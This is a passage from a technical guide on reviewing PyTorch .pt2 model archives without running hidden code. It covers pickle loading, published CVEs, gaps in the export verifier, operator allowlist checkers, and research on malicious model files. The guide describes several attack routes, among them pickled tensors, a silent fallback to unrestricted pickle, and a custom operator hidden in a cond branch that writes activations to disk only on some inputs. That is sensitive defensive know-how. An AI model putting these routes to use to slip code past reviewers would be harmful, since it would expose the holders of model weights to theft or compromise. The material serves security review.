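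## Reading a .pt2 file without running code from it

The checks so far start from an `ExportedProgram` in memory, but a researcher usually sends a file. Calling `torch.export.load` to inspect the graph can run code hidden in the file's pickle data before the graph appears. A `.pt2` file is an ordinary zip archive that stores the graph as text, so a reviewer can read the graph without calling `torch.export.load`.

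### What the archive contains

PyTorch's *pt2 archive.md* lists two functions that write this format. `torch.export.save` stores an exported program. `aoti_compile_and_package` stores the output of AOTInductor, the version of Inductor that compiles a program ahead of time so it can run without Python. The first three columns below follow PyTorch's *PT2 Archive Spec* (2025).

| Part | Contents | Format | Can it run code when PyTorch loads it? |
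| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `archive_format`, `byteorder`, `.data/` | Format name, byte order, archive version, a hash | Text | No |
| `models/` | The graph, its signature and other details of each model | JSON | Possibly, through the strings that describe shapes |
| `data/weights/` | Parameters and buffers | Raw numbers, with a JSON list of names and shapes | Only if the list marks a tensor as pickled |
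| `data/constants/` | Constant tensors, some buffers, TorchBind objects | Raw numbers, JSON and serialized objects | Yes, for the objects |
| `data/sample_inputs/` | The example inputs used for the export | Files from `torch.save` | Yes, through pickle |
| `data/aotinductor/` | Compiled libraries, GPU binaries, generated C++ | Machine code and text | Yes |
| `extra/` | Anything the author added | Any | That depends on the program that reads it |

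A TorchBind object is an instance of a C++ class that a library has registered with PyTorch. PyTorch has to call that class's code to rebuild the object. The hash in `.data/` can reveal a damaged file, but it is not a signature, since anyone who edits an archive can generate a new hash.

AOTInductor packages are the hardest to review. Each contains a shared library (`.so`), usually with the C++ source next to it, but nothing proves that the library was built from that source. If the model uses custom operators, a JSON file lists the calls that the compiled code passes back to PyTorch. A reviewer can't assume this list is complete, because machine code can call anything the process can reach. The holders of the weights should refuse such packages and compile the reviewed graph themselves. They should also not inspect packages with the lower-level function `load_pt2`, because it loads everything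 in the archive, including the compiled libraries.

### When the graph names an unknown operator

Each node in the JSON file has a `target`, such as `"torch.ops.aten.relu.default"`. The loader in PyTorch 2.6.0's *serialize.py* turns this string back into an operator by splitting it at the dots and looking up each part in turn, starting from the `torch` module. It raises an error if the lookup returns an ordinary Python function instead of an operator.

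The same thing happens with `torch.ops.mylib.numpy_sin.default` if the process hasn't registered `numpy_sin`. The lookup fails, and the loader stops with a `SerializeError` that includes the node. This protection is useful because a file can't bring its own operator. However, the 2.6.0 loader rebuilds the constants, then the sample inputs, then the graph, so a file could run code from its pickled constants before failing on an unknown operator. The reviewer would see only the failure.

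The error also tempts people to import the author's package so that the file will load, and that import runs the author's code. Someone who only wants to read the graph can register an empty placeholder instead:

```python
torch.library.define("mylib::numpy_sin", "(Tensor x) -> Tensor")
```

The 2.6.0 loader needs only the operator's schema. It reads the shape of every result from the file instead of calling a fake kernel, so the shapes in a freshly loaded graph come from the file's supplier and are unverified until someone recalculates them.

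Shapes also make the JSON potentially unsafe to load with PyTorch. If a dimension can vary, the file describes it with a string such as `s0` or `2*s0`. The 2.6.0 loader passes this string to `sympify`, a function from the algebra library SymPy that uses Python's `eval` internally. Python's `json` module reads the same string only as text.

### Pickle and the weights_only restriction

A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small virtual machine. Some instructions put a number or a string on a stack. Others import a function or class by name, or call it with arguments from the stack. An ordinary pickle uses these to rebuild an object, for example by importing `OrderedDict` and calling it. Python's standard unpickler will import and call any function or class named in the file, so a malicious file can run code without exploiting a bug in Python.

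Files from `torch.save` contain such a pickle. According to PyTorch, they are also zip archives, with the numbers of each tensor in separate files and the rest of the object in `data.pkl`. Since version 2.6, `torch.load` has read them with `weights_only=True` by default. This setting uses PyTorch's own unpickler, which cannot import modules dynamically and accepts only names on an allowlist. According to PyTorch's *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, the list includes the functions that rebuild tensors, `torch.nn.Parameter` and a few containers such as `OrderedDict`. Users can add classes with `add_safe_globals`.

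In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki described the effects of the new default. Dictionaries of plain tensors still load, but whole modules fail to load. Tensor subclasses and NumPy arrays load only after the user has allowed their classes, and the error message includes instructions for doing so. A reviewer should treat a supplier's request to allow more classes, or to set `weights_only=False`, as a request to trust more code.

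`torch.load` has the same warning about untrusted data as `torch.export.load`, even though it now restricts what it loads by default. The record of the past two years supports the warning.

### Three published flaws

CVE-2025-32434 is a publicly reported security flaw that let files run code even when the user had set `weights_only=True`. It was disclosed in April 2025 with a severity of 9.3 out of 10, and PyTorch 2.6 fixed it. In the forum thread *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a user who couldn't upgrade tried to copy ten of the changes into the old version and got a series of test errors. Someone replied that a backport made little sense and that the flaw matters only to people who load untrusted models, a group that includes reviewers of other people's programs.

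CVE-2026-24747 is a second flaw in the same restricted unpickler. The unpickler did not properly validate some pickle instructions or check that a tensor's declared size matched the data in the file. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) rates the flaw 8.8 because a crafted file could corrupt the process's memory and potentially run code. Version 2.10 fixed it, so anyone who upgraded only to 2.6 after the first flaw was still vulnerable.

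CVE-2026-4538 affects the `.pt2` format directly. In March 2026, ez-lbz (2026), in *pytorch PyTorch 2.10.0 Release deserialize*, reported two ways in which `torch.export.load` can end up using unrestricted pickle:

- The JSON list of weights has a field named `use_pickle`. If the author of the file sets it to true, the loader unpickles that tensor without the restriction.
- When the restricted unpickler raises an error on another part of the file, the loader catches the error and tries again with `weights_only=False`.

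The second route removes the protection where it is needed most, because the restricted unpickler ought to reject a malicious file. The report came with a proposed fix, pull request 176791.

There is no sign that PyTorch has fixed this. In late November 2026, vuln.today's *Pytorch CVE-2026-4538* (2026) listed no patch and no corrected version of the `torch` package, and its description of the flaw still noted that the project had not responded to the pull request. In PyTorch's documentation for version 2.14, `torch.export.load` also still has no argument for turning unrestricted pickle off. Vulnerability databases can lag behind the code, so it's worth checking the installed copy, including version 2.15:

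```python
import inspect
from torch._export.serde import serialize
from torch.export.pt2_archive import _package

for module in (serialize, _package):
    for line in inspect.getsource(module).splitlines():
        if "weights_only=False" in line:
            print(module.__name__, line.strip())
```

Each line of output is a place to read more closely. An empty result is encouraging but doesn't rule out pickle elsewhere.

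The official severity score is 1.9, and Red Hat's is 5.3. Both are low partly because the scorers assumed that an attacker already has local access to the machine. That assumption doesn't fit a reviewer, who copies a stranger's file onto the machine and opens it.

### What PyTorch counts as a vulnerability

The project's rules may explain the lack of a response. In version 2.6.0, PyTorch's *Security Policy* states that "Pytorch models are programs" and that running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code. It also says that none of the risks in its section on safe use count as vulnerabilities in PyTorch. These include untrusted models, malicious inputs, leaks of private data and the distributed features.

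By that standard, a `.pt2` file that runs code through pickle could be behaving as documented. The boundary isn't entirely clear, since PyTorch treated both flaws in `weights_only` as bugs and fixed them. Either way, a reviewer should not expect a security fix for every way a model file can run code.

The policy's advice on file formats is more useful. It ranks safetensors as the safest format but also the most limited. A safetensors file holds a JSON header with names, types, shapes and positions, followed by raw numbers, so it contains nothing to execute. In the 2.6.0 text, the developers describe `weights_only=True` as secure to their knowledge, but with a much larger attack surface than safetensors. That wording is out of date, because an October 2025 change added the limitations of `weights_only` to the policy, according to the history of PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*.

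PyTorch recommends running untrusted models in a sandbox, but tells users not to give them sensitive data even there. A sandbox can protect the rest of the machine, but the model can still misuse any data it receives. Someone protecting weights can use a sandbox to examine a program with random weights, but this doesn't replace the review.

According to the same policy, PyTorch's distributed features have no authorization and don't encrypt messages. Anyone who can reach a distributed job over the network can run code with the job's permissions. The process that opens an unknown file should therefore have no network access.

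### What happened in other frameworks

PyTorch is not unusual among machine-learning frameworks. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) compared the five most widely used frameworks and five model-sharing sites in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. They first read the official documentation to see what security each one offers. For PyTorch, they looked at `torch.load`, not at `.pt2` files. They then reverse-engineered the two frameworks that offer to load a complete model securely: Keras, with its "safe mode", and Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models.

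Both store the structure of a model as JSON. The researchers found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a file run arbitrary code during loading. They uploaded their six test files to Hugging Face, with its permission, several weeks after the flaws became public. Hugging Face was the only one of the five sites with built-in scanners.

| Flaw | How the developers fixed it | Hugging Face's label |
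| --- | --- | --- |
| Keras: the JSON could name any Python function as a layer | Allowed only a few trusted modules | Unsafe |
| Keras: a layer could call Keras's own functions, including one that turns safe mode off | Allowed only certain objects in those modules and blocked some functions | None, because one scanner never finished |
| Keras: safe mode had no effect on an older file format | Extended it to that format | Unsafe |
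| Skops: a chain of attribute lookups could reach Python's internals | Showed the user every attribute for approval | Safe |
| Skops: the library checked one name and called another | Required the two to match | Safe |
| Skops: when making a model's information page, it switched to unrestricted pickle if the file was not a zip archive | Required the user's explicit permission | Unsafe |

Several of these resemble problems with `.pt2` files. The last is the same kind of silent fallback that ez-lbz reported. The second shows why an allowlist should name individual functions. Keras trusted whole modules, so an attacker could build an exploit from functions inside them. Digregorio and colleagues conclude that no file format guarantees security, because security depends on what the loader does with the contents. They point to ONNX, a model format with a limited set of predefined operators, as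 leaving less to attack. A PyTorch graph with a strict operator allowlist is similar, provided that the reviewer applies the list before PyTorch loads the file.

The scanners are a weak substitute for such a list. Two of the six malicious files got the label "Safe" because no scanner supported the Skops format. Two of the scanners also flagged harmless Keras models for containing a certain type of layer. One tool that looks for dangerous pickles relied on the file's extension, so it flagged a malicious pickle with the extension `.pkl` or `.pt` but reported the same file as "not a pickle" with `.json` or `.keras`.

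In the last part of the study, 53 people who had loaded or shared models rated how comfortable they would be running short scripts. Turning on Keras's safe mode raised the average from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10, and the number worried about arbitrary code fell from 44 to 8. For PyTorch, `weights_only=True` raised the average from 5.9 to 7.0. With `weights_only=False`, which lets a file run arbitrary code, only 28 of the 53 mentioned that risk. The sample is small and the researchers recruited it partly through social media, but the results suggest that when a colleague says they loaded a file safely, a reviewer should ask how.

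### Reading the graph as plain data

A short script can list the operators in a `.pt2` file without importing PyTorch. ExTorch, a library for the Elixir language, has a similar function, `read_schema`, that returns the graph as plain lists and maps. In Python:

```python
import json, re, zipfile

ALLOWED = re.compile(
    r"([^/]+/)?(archive_format|byteorder|\.data/(version|serialization_id)"
    r"|models/[^/]+\.json"
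    r"|data/weights/(weight_\d+|[^/]+_config\.json)"
    r"|data/constants/(tensor_\d+|[^/]+_config\.json))")

def dicts(value):
    if isinstance(value, dict):
        yield value
        value = list(value.values())
    if isinstance(value, list):
        for item in value:
            yield from dicts(item)

def read_pt2(path):
    seen, targets = set(), []
    with zipfile.ZipFile(path) as archive:
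        for entry in archive.infolist():
            name = entry.filename
            empty = "sample_inputs/" in name and entry.file_size == 0
            if name in seen or not (ALLOWED.fullmatch(name) or empty):
                raise ValueError("refused: " + name)
            seen.add(name)
            if not name.endswith(".json"):
                continue
            for d in dicts(json.loads(archive.read(entry))):
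                if d.get("use_pickle"):
                    raise ValueError("pickled tensor in " + name)
                if not re.fullmatch(r"[su]?\d+", d.get("expr_str", "0")):
                    raise ValueError("complex shape in " + name)
                if "target" in d and "inputs" in d:
                    targets.append(d["target"])
    return targets
```

It returns `torch.ops.aten.linear.default` and `torch.ops.aten.relu.default` for the small model from the beginning. It searches the JSON at every depth because PyTorch stores a subgraph, such as one branch of a `torch.cond`, inside the arguments of the node that uses it. A script that read only the top-level list of nodes would miss the operators in both branches.

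The script accepts only the parts of the archive that hold data, so it refuses compiled libraries, TorchBind objects, extra files and pickled sample inputs. Many legitimate files will be refused because they contain sample inputs. To avoid this, the author can set `ep.example_inputs = None` before saving, and the 2.6.0 loader skips the empty entry. The script also refuses shapes such as `2*s0` that are more complicated than a single symbol or number. A reviewer who needs those can write a parser that permits only arithmetic. A new PyTorch version may add a harmless file to the archive, which the script will refuse until someone checks the file and extends the pattern.

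The script rejects duplicate names because two programs can read the same zip archive differently. If an archive has two entries named `models/model.json`, the reviewer might see one in Python while PyTorch loads the other. vuln.today lists a related flaw in PickleScan, a tool for finding malicious pickles, which an attacker could bypass by changing a few bits in a zip header. Checking for duplicates doesn't catch every such trick, so the machine with the weights should receive a new file written by the reviewer.

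### From the supplied file to the reviewed one

The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Run `read_pt2` on a machine without valuable weights, and send the file back if the script refuses it. Python's `pickletools.dis` can print the instructions in a suspicious pickle without executing them, which helps an investigation but is a poor basis for approval.

2. Check the operators and their arguments against the allowlist, still working from the JSON.

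3. Load the file with `torch.export.load` in a separate process that has no network, no access to weights and none of the author's packages. A virtual machine that the reviewer deletes afterwards is better than a container on a shared machine. Use placeholders for any custom operators.

4. In that process, set the sample inputs to `None` and save the program again with `torch.export.save`. Then run `read_pt2` on the new file outside the process and compare its graph with the one from step 2. The second check is necessary because a file that took control of the process in step 3 could also have changed what the process wrote.

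5. Record a cryptographic hash of the new file. The machine with the weights should accept only a file with that hash.

The archive doesn't need to contain the program's weights. The researcher can export the program with random weights, as described earlier, and the holders can load the real ones from a safetensors file and copy them into the module with `load_state_dict`. If the researcher has trained an addition, such as a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input, they can send its weights as safetensors too. Constant tensors stay in the archive as raw numbers.

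Recent versions of PyTorch can store a quantized model's compressed numbers directly once its tensor subclasses have been flattened. For example, according to PyTorch, version 2.12 added support in `torch.export.save` for the data type that Microscaling formats use for their shared scales.

### Saved compile caches

Compiling the reviewed graph can take minutes, so people reuse earlier results. Inductor keeps a cache directory on disk, and `torch.compiler.save_cache_artifacts` packs cached results into one object for use on another machine. These caches contain generated Python code, compiled kernels and pickled data. They need the same treatment as an AOTInductor package, even when they come with a harmless graph.

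Anyone who can write to PyTorch's compiler cache could also attach different code to an approved graph without changing the `.pt2` file or its hash. PyTorch looks up cache entries by a hash of the graph and the compiler settings, and if it finds a match, it runs the stored code instead of compiling the graph again. The holders of the weights should point `TORCHINDUCTOR_CACHE_DIR` at a new, empty directory that only their own account can write to and turn off any shared remote cache, even though this makes the first run slower.

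## Checking which operators an exported graph contains

After loading the rewritten file, the reviewer can examine the operators in the `ExportedProgram` as Python objects instead of strings. According to PyTorch, the graph contains only operators from `torch.ops.aten` "and custom operators". Custom operators can do many different things. For example, `mylib::numpy_sin` runs NumPy, and `mylib::scale` writes its input to disk.

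PyTorch does check every exported program, but it looks for malformed graphs, not for unknown operators.

### What the export verifier tests

The check is a Python class named `Verifier`. PyTorch runs it whenever it constructs an `ExportedProgram`, so anything that `torch.export.export` or `torch.export.load` returns has already passed. In the source code of PyTorch 2.6.0, it works like this:

1. It visits the main graph and every subgraph, and rejects any `call_module` or `call_method` node.
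2. At each `call_function` node, it looks at the type of the target. It accepts any `OpOverload`, the class for one overload of a registered operator, and any `HigherOrderOperator`. Other targets have to be on one of two short lists of Python functions.
3. It rejects an `OpOverload` whose schema marks an argument as overwritten. It skips this test for the training form of the graph, which is what `torch.export` now returns by default.
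4. It passes the target to a method named `check_valid_op`, whose entire body is `pass`.
5. It lets `get_attr` nodes read only subgraphs and one kind of compiled module.
6. It compares the program's signature with the graph, for example to confirm that every parameter in the signature exists.

Any registered custom operator passes because of steps 2 and 4. `torch.ops.mylib.numpy_sin.default` is an `OpOverload`, just like `torch.ops.aten.relu.default`, and the default verifier doesn't check the operator's name.

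The verifier accepts custom operators by design. PyTorch's *Export IR Specification* states that export should capture users' programs as faithfully as possible, and it keeps the custom operators that a model calls unchanged. If the verifier rejected them, export would be useless for every model with its own attention kernel. The check is mainly meant to catch bugs in code that transforms graphs. For example, one test in PyTorch's *test_verifier.py* replaces `aten::add.Tensor` with the in-place `aten::add_.Tensor` and checks that the verifier raises an error.

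For a reviewer, several other things get past it:

| In the program | Why it passes |
| --- | --- |
| `mylib::total`, which doubles its input but declares no mutation | The verifier reads only the declared schema |
| A file path or a piece of Python code as a string argument | It doesn't examine a node's arguments |
| An `Int8Weight` wrapped in `nn.Parameter` | It uses `isinstance`, which accepts subclasses |
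| A TorchBind object | It requires only that the object's name is among the program's constants |
| A compiled module for a particular device | It looks at the class's name, `LoweredBackendModule`, and at the types of a few fields |

The last of these holds a compiled program as a string of bytes, which can be as opaque as a shared library. A `.pt2` file also contains the name of the verifier PyTorch should use when loading it, so the file's author can choose the training form and avoid the test for mutations.

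### Python functions in the graph

Because of the two lists in step 2, an exported graph can contain a few functions that are not operators. In version 2.6.0, the lists contain 23 Python built-ins and 12 functions from `torch`.

Most of the built-ins, such as `operator.mul` and `math.floor`, do arithmetic on shapes. `operator.getitem` picks one result from an operator that returns several. Because the verifier ignores arguments, a graph can also apply these functions to other values. `operator.add` on two tensors is a tensor addition without an ATen name, and `operator.eq` on an opaque object calls the `__eq__` method that the object's author wrote.

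Some of the 12 `torch` functions change the current thread's state by switching gradients on or off, or by starting or ending autocast, a setting under which PyTorch runs some operators at lower precision. The verifier doesn't check that a graph restores the old state, so a graph could affect code that runs after it. The developers left a comment above this list as a reminder to remove it, but the list has grown since an earlier copy of the file from PyTorch, which has 21 built-ins and 8 `torch` functions.

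It matters what else the developers add. Another file in the source code of PyTorch defines `_call_custom_autograd_function_in_pre_dispatch`, which takes the name of a Python class as a string, imports the module that contains the class, and calls it. The developers needed a way to put custom gradient code into exported graphs. Their comment calls the solution "pretty bad" because the function has no schema. If a graph contained this function, a single string would determine which code the process imports and runs. The 2.6.0 verifier would reject it, but later versions may not. This prints the rules of the installed version, including 2.15:

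```python
import inspect, torch._export.verifier as verifier
print(inspect.getsource(verifier))
```

The same file registers `export::access_subclass_inner_tensor`, one of PyTorch's own operators outside the `aten` namespace. It takes a tensor subclass and an attribute name, and returns the inner tensor stored under that name. A graph can therefore contain operator names that don't start with `aten` even if the model's author never registered an operator.

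### Decomposing to Core ATen

The simplest way to get a stricter graph is to call `run_decompositions` with its default table, which is meant to produce a graph of Core ATen operators. Each entry maps an operator to a Python function that does the same work using simpler operators. PyTorch calls that function while retracing the program and records the operators the function calls. For example, `aten::conv2d` becomes `aten::convolution`, which also handles one-dimensional convolutions.

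Users can change the decomposition table. An example in PyTorch's documentation replaces the entry for `aten::conv2d` with a function that computes the convolution and doubles the result. The new graph contains an extra multiplication, and the model gives different results. An author who sends both an original graph and a decomposed one could use this to make them compute different things. The reviewer should run the decomposition, or ignore the original and review only the graph that will run.

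A reviewer can also use the table to get rid of a custom operator:

```python
table = torch.export.default_decompositions()
table[torch.ops.mylib.numpy_sin.default] = (
    lambda x: torch.ops.aten.sin.default(x))
ep = ep.run_decompositions(table)
```

The retraced graph should contain `aten::sin` instead of the NumPy operator, so the machine with the weights won't need the author's library. This works only if the reviewer knows what the operator is meant to compute, so it's worth using an isolated machine to compare the two versions on random inputs.

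Decomposition can still leave operators outside Core ATen in the graph, because an operator that is in neither the core set nor the decomposition table stays as it is. According to PyTorch, the developers chose the core set by surveying the operators used by models in public GitHub repositories. According to an older version of the PyTorch documentation, nobody had yet evaluated many rarely used operators, and the set couldn't be considered complete until somebody did.

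PyTorch marks core operators with a tag, `torch.Tag.core`, and a verifier can test for it. The empty method `check_valid_op` exists for rules like this. A subclass of `Verifier` may override it, although PyTorch raises an error if the subclass tries to override the main `check` method:

```python
from torch._export.verifier import SpecViolationError, Verifier

class CoreOnly(Verifier):
    dialect = "CORE_ONLY"

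    def check_valid_op(self, op):
        if (isinstance(op, torch._ops.OpOverload)
                and torch.Tag.core not in op.tags):
            raise SpecViolationError(f"{op} is not Core ATen")

CoreOnly().check(ep.run_decompositions())
```

Requiring the `core` tag rejects `numpy_sin`, which has no tags, but PyTorch lets hostile authors put that tag on their own operators. Also requiring the `aten` namespace doesn't prevent this, because a package can add new operators to `aten`. The tag is useful for finding operators that somebody forgot to decompose. To keep out unknown code, a reviewer needs a list of the exact operator names to allow.

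### The Edge dialect and its exceptions

ExecuTorch, PyTorch's software for running models on phones and small devices, has a stricter graph format called the Edge dialect. Its verifier rejects ATen operators outside the core set and has a table of the data types each operator may receive. Whoever controls the conversion can add operators to an exception list.

Conversion to the Edge dialect also changes the node targets from the usual PyTorch operators to "Edge ops", as PyTorch's *Export IR Specification* warns people who write graph transformations. For instance, `torch.ops.aten.full.default` becomes `exir_ops.edge.aten.full.default`. An allowlist of ordinary operators won't match Edge ops, so it is easier to apply the list before the conversion.

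Real models often need more than the core set. Hugging Face's *ExecuTorch exporter* (2026), which the company tested with PyTorch 2.12, converts models from its widely used Transformers library. It adds 12 operators to the exception list:

| Operators | Where they come from |
| --- | --- |
| `_fft_c2c` | Fourier transforms in FNet |
| `bucketize`, `_is_all_true` | T5, BART and related language models |
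| `polar` | Position encoding in SeamlessM4T, a translation model |
| `rand_like`, `randn_like`, `randint.low` | Random numbers, for example for dropout |
| `bincount`, `cummax`, `cummin`, `searchsorted`, `unique_consecutive` | Counting, running extremes, searching and removing duplicates |

All 12 exceptions are ATen operators, so permitting them doesn't permit anyone's private code. However, a reviewer who accepts only Core ATen operators will have to reject some well-known models.

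Before tracing, the exporter also replaces several PyTorch functions with versions that use different operators, so that models pass the Edge verifier. `torch.topk` becomes a sort followed by a selection, and `torch.bernoulli` becomes a comparison with random numbers. The exporter uses the plain mathematical version of attention, because on a GPU the tracer would otherwise pick a fused operator that the verifier rejects. These changes also help a reviewer by replacing specialised operators with more familiar ones.

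The exporter also patches the verifier. The table of data types has no entries for complex numbers, so some valid models fail verification. Hugging Face wraps the function that makes this check and ignores its error if the message contains "mismatched dtypes" and the name of a complex type. The developers call these errors "purely cosmetic", but the patch would also suppress a genuine mismatch reported in the same message.

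The patch is temporary and has a legitimate purpose, and Hugging Face's *Exporters* describes the whole feature as experimental. The patch also shows how easy it is to change a verifier, which is ordinary Python that any package in the exporting process can partly replace. A supplier's statement that a program passed verification therefore has little value until the reviewer repeats the check in a clean process.

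### What higher-order operators hide

A common way to list a program's operators is to loop over `ep.graph.nodes`. That loop covers only the top level. When a model uses `torch.cond`, PyTorch stores each branch as a separate graph and attaches it to the main one as a submodule. PyTorch illustrates this with a function that returns either the sine or the cosine of its input. Condensed, and without the input nodes, its graph is:

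```
%true_graph_0  = get_attr[target=true_graph_0]
%false_graph_0 = get_attr[target=false_graph_0]
%result        = torch.ops.higher_order.cond(
                     %pred, %true_graph_0, %false_graph_0, [%x])
```

The sine and cosine are missing from this list. PyTorch's operators for loops, scans and maps work the same way, and a subgraph can contain further subgraphs. The problem is easy to overlook because `print(ep)` does show the branches.

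Higher-order operators have no fixed schema either, because their arguments depend on the graphs they receive. PyTorch's own tests work out a schema from each node. An allowlist check therefore has to identify `cond` by its operator object and check the subgraphs separately.

With some higher-order operators, even a complete search of the subgraphs isn't enough, because the code that runs is not in a graph:

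| Operator | What the node contains | Where the code is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `triton_kernel_wrapper_mutation` | Tensors, the number of copies to run, and index numbers | In a table in the process's memory |
| `call_torchbind` | A TorchBind object, the name of a method, and its arguments | In a C++ library |
| `executorch_call_delegate` | A compiled module and its inputs | In the module's bytes |

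The Triton node identifies its kernel only by `kernel_idx` and refers to the kernel's constant arguments by a second index. The same `kernel_idx` can refer to different kernels in two processes, so anyone who permits this operator has to look up both indices in the process that will run the graph.

Every TorchBind call has the target `call_torchbind`, and only a string argument identifies the method that runs. The method is C++ code that can do anything the process can do. Like an opaque object of a reference type, a TorchBind object can also carry tensors between nodes without this appearing in the graph. Ordinary custom operators can take TorchBind objects too, and PyTorch represents those that do with a subclass of `OpOverload`, which the export verifier accepts.

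The built-in `print` operator, which can write activations to a log, is also higher-order, so the verifier accepts it without checking its name. A reviewer should reject all higher-order operators by default and allow `cond` or a loop only when a model needs it.

### An allowlist checker

The function below follows every `get_attr` node into its subgraph and returns a list of everything it doesn't recognise:

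```python
import operator, torch
from torch._ops import OpOverload
from torch.fx import GraphModule, Node
from torch.utils._pytree import tree_leaves

TENSORS = (torch.Tensor, torch.nn.Parameter)
VALUES = (Node, int, float, bool, type(None), torch.dtype,
          torch.device, torch.layout, torch.memory_format)
STRINGS = {"none", "tanh"}                  # the options of aten::gelu
SPECIAL = (torch.ops.higher_order.cond, operator.getitem)

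def exact(value, types):
    return any(type(value) is t for t in types)

def refused(ep, schemas):
    held = [*ep.state_dict.items(), *ep.constants.items()]
    bad = [name for name, v in held if not exact(v, TENSORS)]

    def visit(gm, path):
        for node in gm.graph.nodes:
            t = node.target
            ok = all(exact(v, VALUES) or (type(v) is str and v in STRINGS)
                     for v in tree_leaves((node.args, node.kwargs)))
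            if node.op == "get_attr":
                sub = getattr(gm, t, None)
                ok = isinstance(sub, GraphModule)
                if ok:
                    visit(sub, path + t + "/")
            elif node.op == "call_function":
                ok = ok and (any(t is s for s in SPECIAL)
                    or (type(t) is OpOverload and str(t._schema) in schemas))
            elif node.op not in ("placeholder", "output"):
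                ok = False
            if not ok:
                bad.append(f"{path}{node.name}: {t}")

    visit(ep.graph_module, "")
    return bad
```

The allowlist, `schemas`, is a set of strings such as `aten::gt.Scalar(Tensor self, Scalar other) -> Tensor`. Each string contains an operator's namespace, name, overload and types, so one comparison checks them all. Re-registering a custom operator under the same name but with different mutation annotations changes its string, so it no longer matches the allowlist. If only the operator's implementation changes, it still passes, and detecting the change requires checking the code itself.

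The reviewer should generate the strings in a process that has imported only PyTorch, and save them as text. PyTorch sometimes changes a schema between versions, for instance by adding an optional argument, so the reviewer needs a separate list for each version.

The `.pt2` file contains operator names but not their schemas. PyTorch takes each schema from the operator registered in the current process. If the reviewer loaded the file with a placeholder for `mylib::numpy_sin`, the function reads the placeholder's schema, which the reviewer wrote. The function therefore has to run again on the machine with the weights, in a process that has registered the real operator.

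The function accepts numbers, data types and devices as constants, but the only strings it accepts are the two options of `aten::gelu`, an activation function that many language models use. Division with rounding takes the strings `"floor"` and `"trunc"`, which a reviewer can add if a model needs them. A better version would allow each string only for one argument of one operator. Stored parameters and constants must be plain tensors, so the function rejects TorchBind objects and tensor subclasses. Flattening a quantized model first avoids the problem with tensor subclasses.

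A program whose input shapes can vary will usually need more entries. It may read a dimension with `aten::sym_size.int`, which has a schema and can go on the normal list. If it also multiplies two dimensions with `operator.mul`, which has no schema, the reviewer can add that function to `SPECIAL`, preferably with a test that its arguments are numbers, not tensors.

PyTorch runs a graph through Python code that it generates from the list of nodes. Someone who can edit the program in memory can change the nodes and leave the old code in place, so the function should inspect a program that the reviewer has just loaded from a checked file. According to PyTorch's release notes, since version 2.9 `ep.module()` adds a call to a submodule named `_guards_fn`, which checks the inputs. The function would reject this call, so it should inspect `ep` itself. `ep.module(check_guards=False)` leaves the call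 out, but the holders of the weights then have to check the input shapes some other way.

### A custom operator inside a branch

Suppose that a researcher sends this model, which uses two of the operators from earlier:

```python
class Gate(torch.nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        h = torch.ops.mylib.numpy_sin(x)
        y = torch.cond(h.sum() > 0,
                       lambda h: torch.ops.mylib.scale(h),
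                       lambda h: h.cos(), (h,))
        return y.relu()

ep = torch.export.export(Gate(), (torch.randn(4),))
```

The top level of the exported graph is roughly this, with the input left out:

```
%numpy_sin     = torch.ops.mylib.numpy_sin.default(%x)
%sum_1         = torch.ops.aten.sum.default(%numpy_sin)
%gt            = torch.ops.aten.gt.Scalar(%sum_1, 0)
%true_graph_0  = get_attr[target=true_graph_0]
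%false_graph_0 = get_attr[target=false_graph_0]
%cond          = torch.ops.higher_order.cond(
                     %gt, %true_graph_0, %false_graph_0, (%numpy_sin,))
%getitem       = operator.getitem(%cond, 0)
%relu          = torch.ops.aten.relu.default(%getitem)
```

The exported program has five operators: `numpy_sin`, `sum`, `gt`, `cond` and `relu`. `getitem` is a Python built-in that takes the single result out of the tuple that `cond` returns. PyTorch's verifier visits both branches of `cond` and accepts the whole program.

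The reviewer permits four ATen operators and first tries a scan of the top level:

```python
aten = torch.ops.aten
schemas = {str(op._schema) for op in (
    aten.sum.default, aten.gt.Scalar, aten.relu.default, aten.cos.default)}

shallow = [n.name for n in ep.graph.nodes
           if type(n.target) is OpOverload
           and str(n.target._schema) not in schemas]
```

The result is `['numpy_sin']`. This is the less dangerous of the two custom operators, and a reviewer who read its source might reasonably add it to the list. The scan would then come back empty. `refused(ep, schemas)` finds both:

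```
['numpy_sin: mylib.numpy_sin.default',
 'true_graph_0/scale: mylib.scale.default']
```

The second operator saves the activations to `foo.pt`, but only when their sum is positive. A test run on inputs with a negative sum would take the cosine branch and write no file. If the researcher replaces `numpy_sin` with `torch.sin` and `scale` with `h.clone()`, and the reviewer adds `aten::sin` and `aten::clone` to the list, `refused` returns an empty list.

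## Deciding which operators to permit

The function `refused` finds every operator missing from the reviewer's list, but someone still has to decide what goes on the list. Research on TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, shows why it is risky to permit everything that comes with PyTorch and examine only the custom operators.

### Built-in functions that reach files and networks

A saved TensorFlow model is a graph of built-in operators, much like an exported PyTorch program. In *My model is malware to you*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for functions that an attacker could misuse in such a graph. They found 1,083 functions in TensorFlow 2.15.0 that persist in a saved model, whether dangerous or not. They then used large language models to classify what these functions can do, such as accessing files or sending network messages. Using 20 of the functions, they built four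 attacks, which leaked a file, exposed the user's IP address, ran arbitrary code and opened a shell.

In *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, Nabeel and Starov (2025) used an AI agent to search TensorFlow 2.18.0 for functions that can read or write files, or send or receive data over a network. The agent went through the source files, looked up the documentation and searched the web. They give no total, but they list seven examples that they checked by hand, four that handle files and three that use the network. Some have a harmless main purpose: one prints tensors and can append them to a file, and another is a debugging aid that can send a tensor to a different machine.

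One of the two malicious demonstration models sends out a private file, and the other downloads a program. Both call a TensorFlow function that runs ordinary Python, and TensorFlow doesn't save that Python with the model. The list of functions is therefore better evidence than the two demonstrations.

Zhu and colleagues tested their attacks against Hugging Face, TensorFlow Hub and the scanning tool ModelScan, and none of the three detected any attack. According to Nabeel and Starov, scanners look for functions with a known dangerous purpose, such as `ReadFile`, and miss a print function that can do the same damage. An allowlist is safer because it blocks anything that nobody has approved. But a reviewer who chooses operators for the list by their names will make the same mistake as the scanners.

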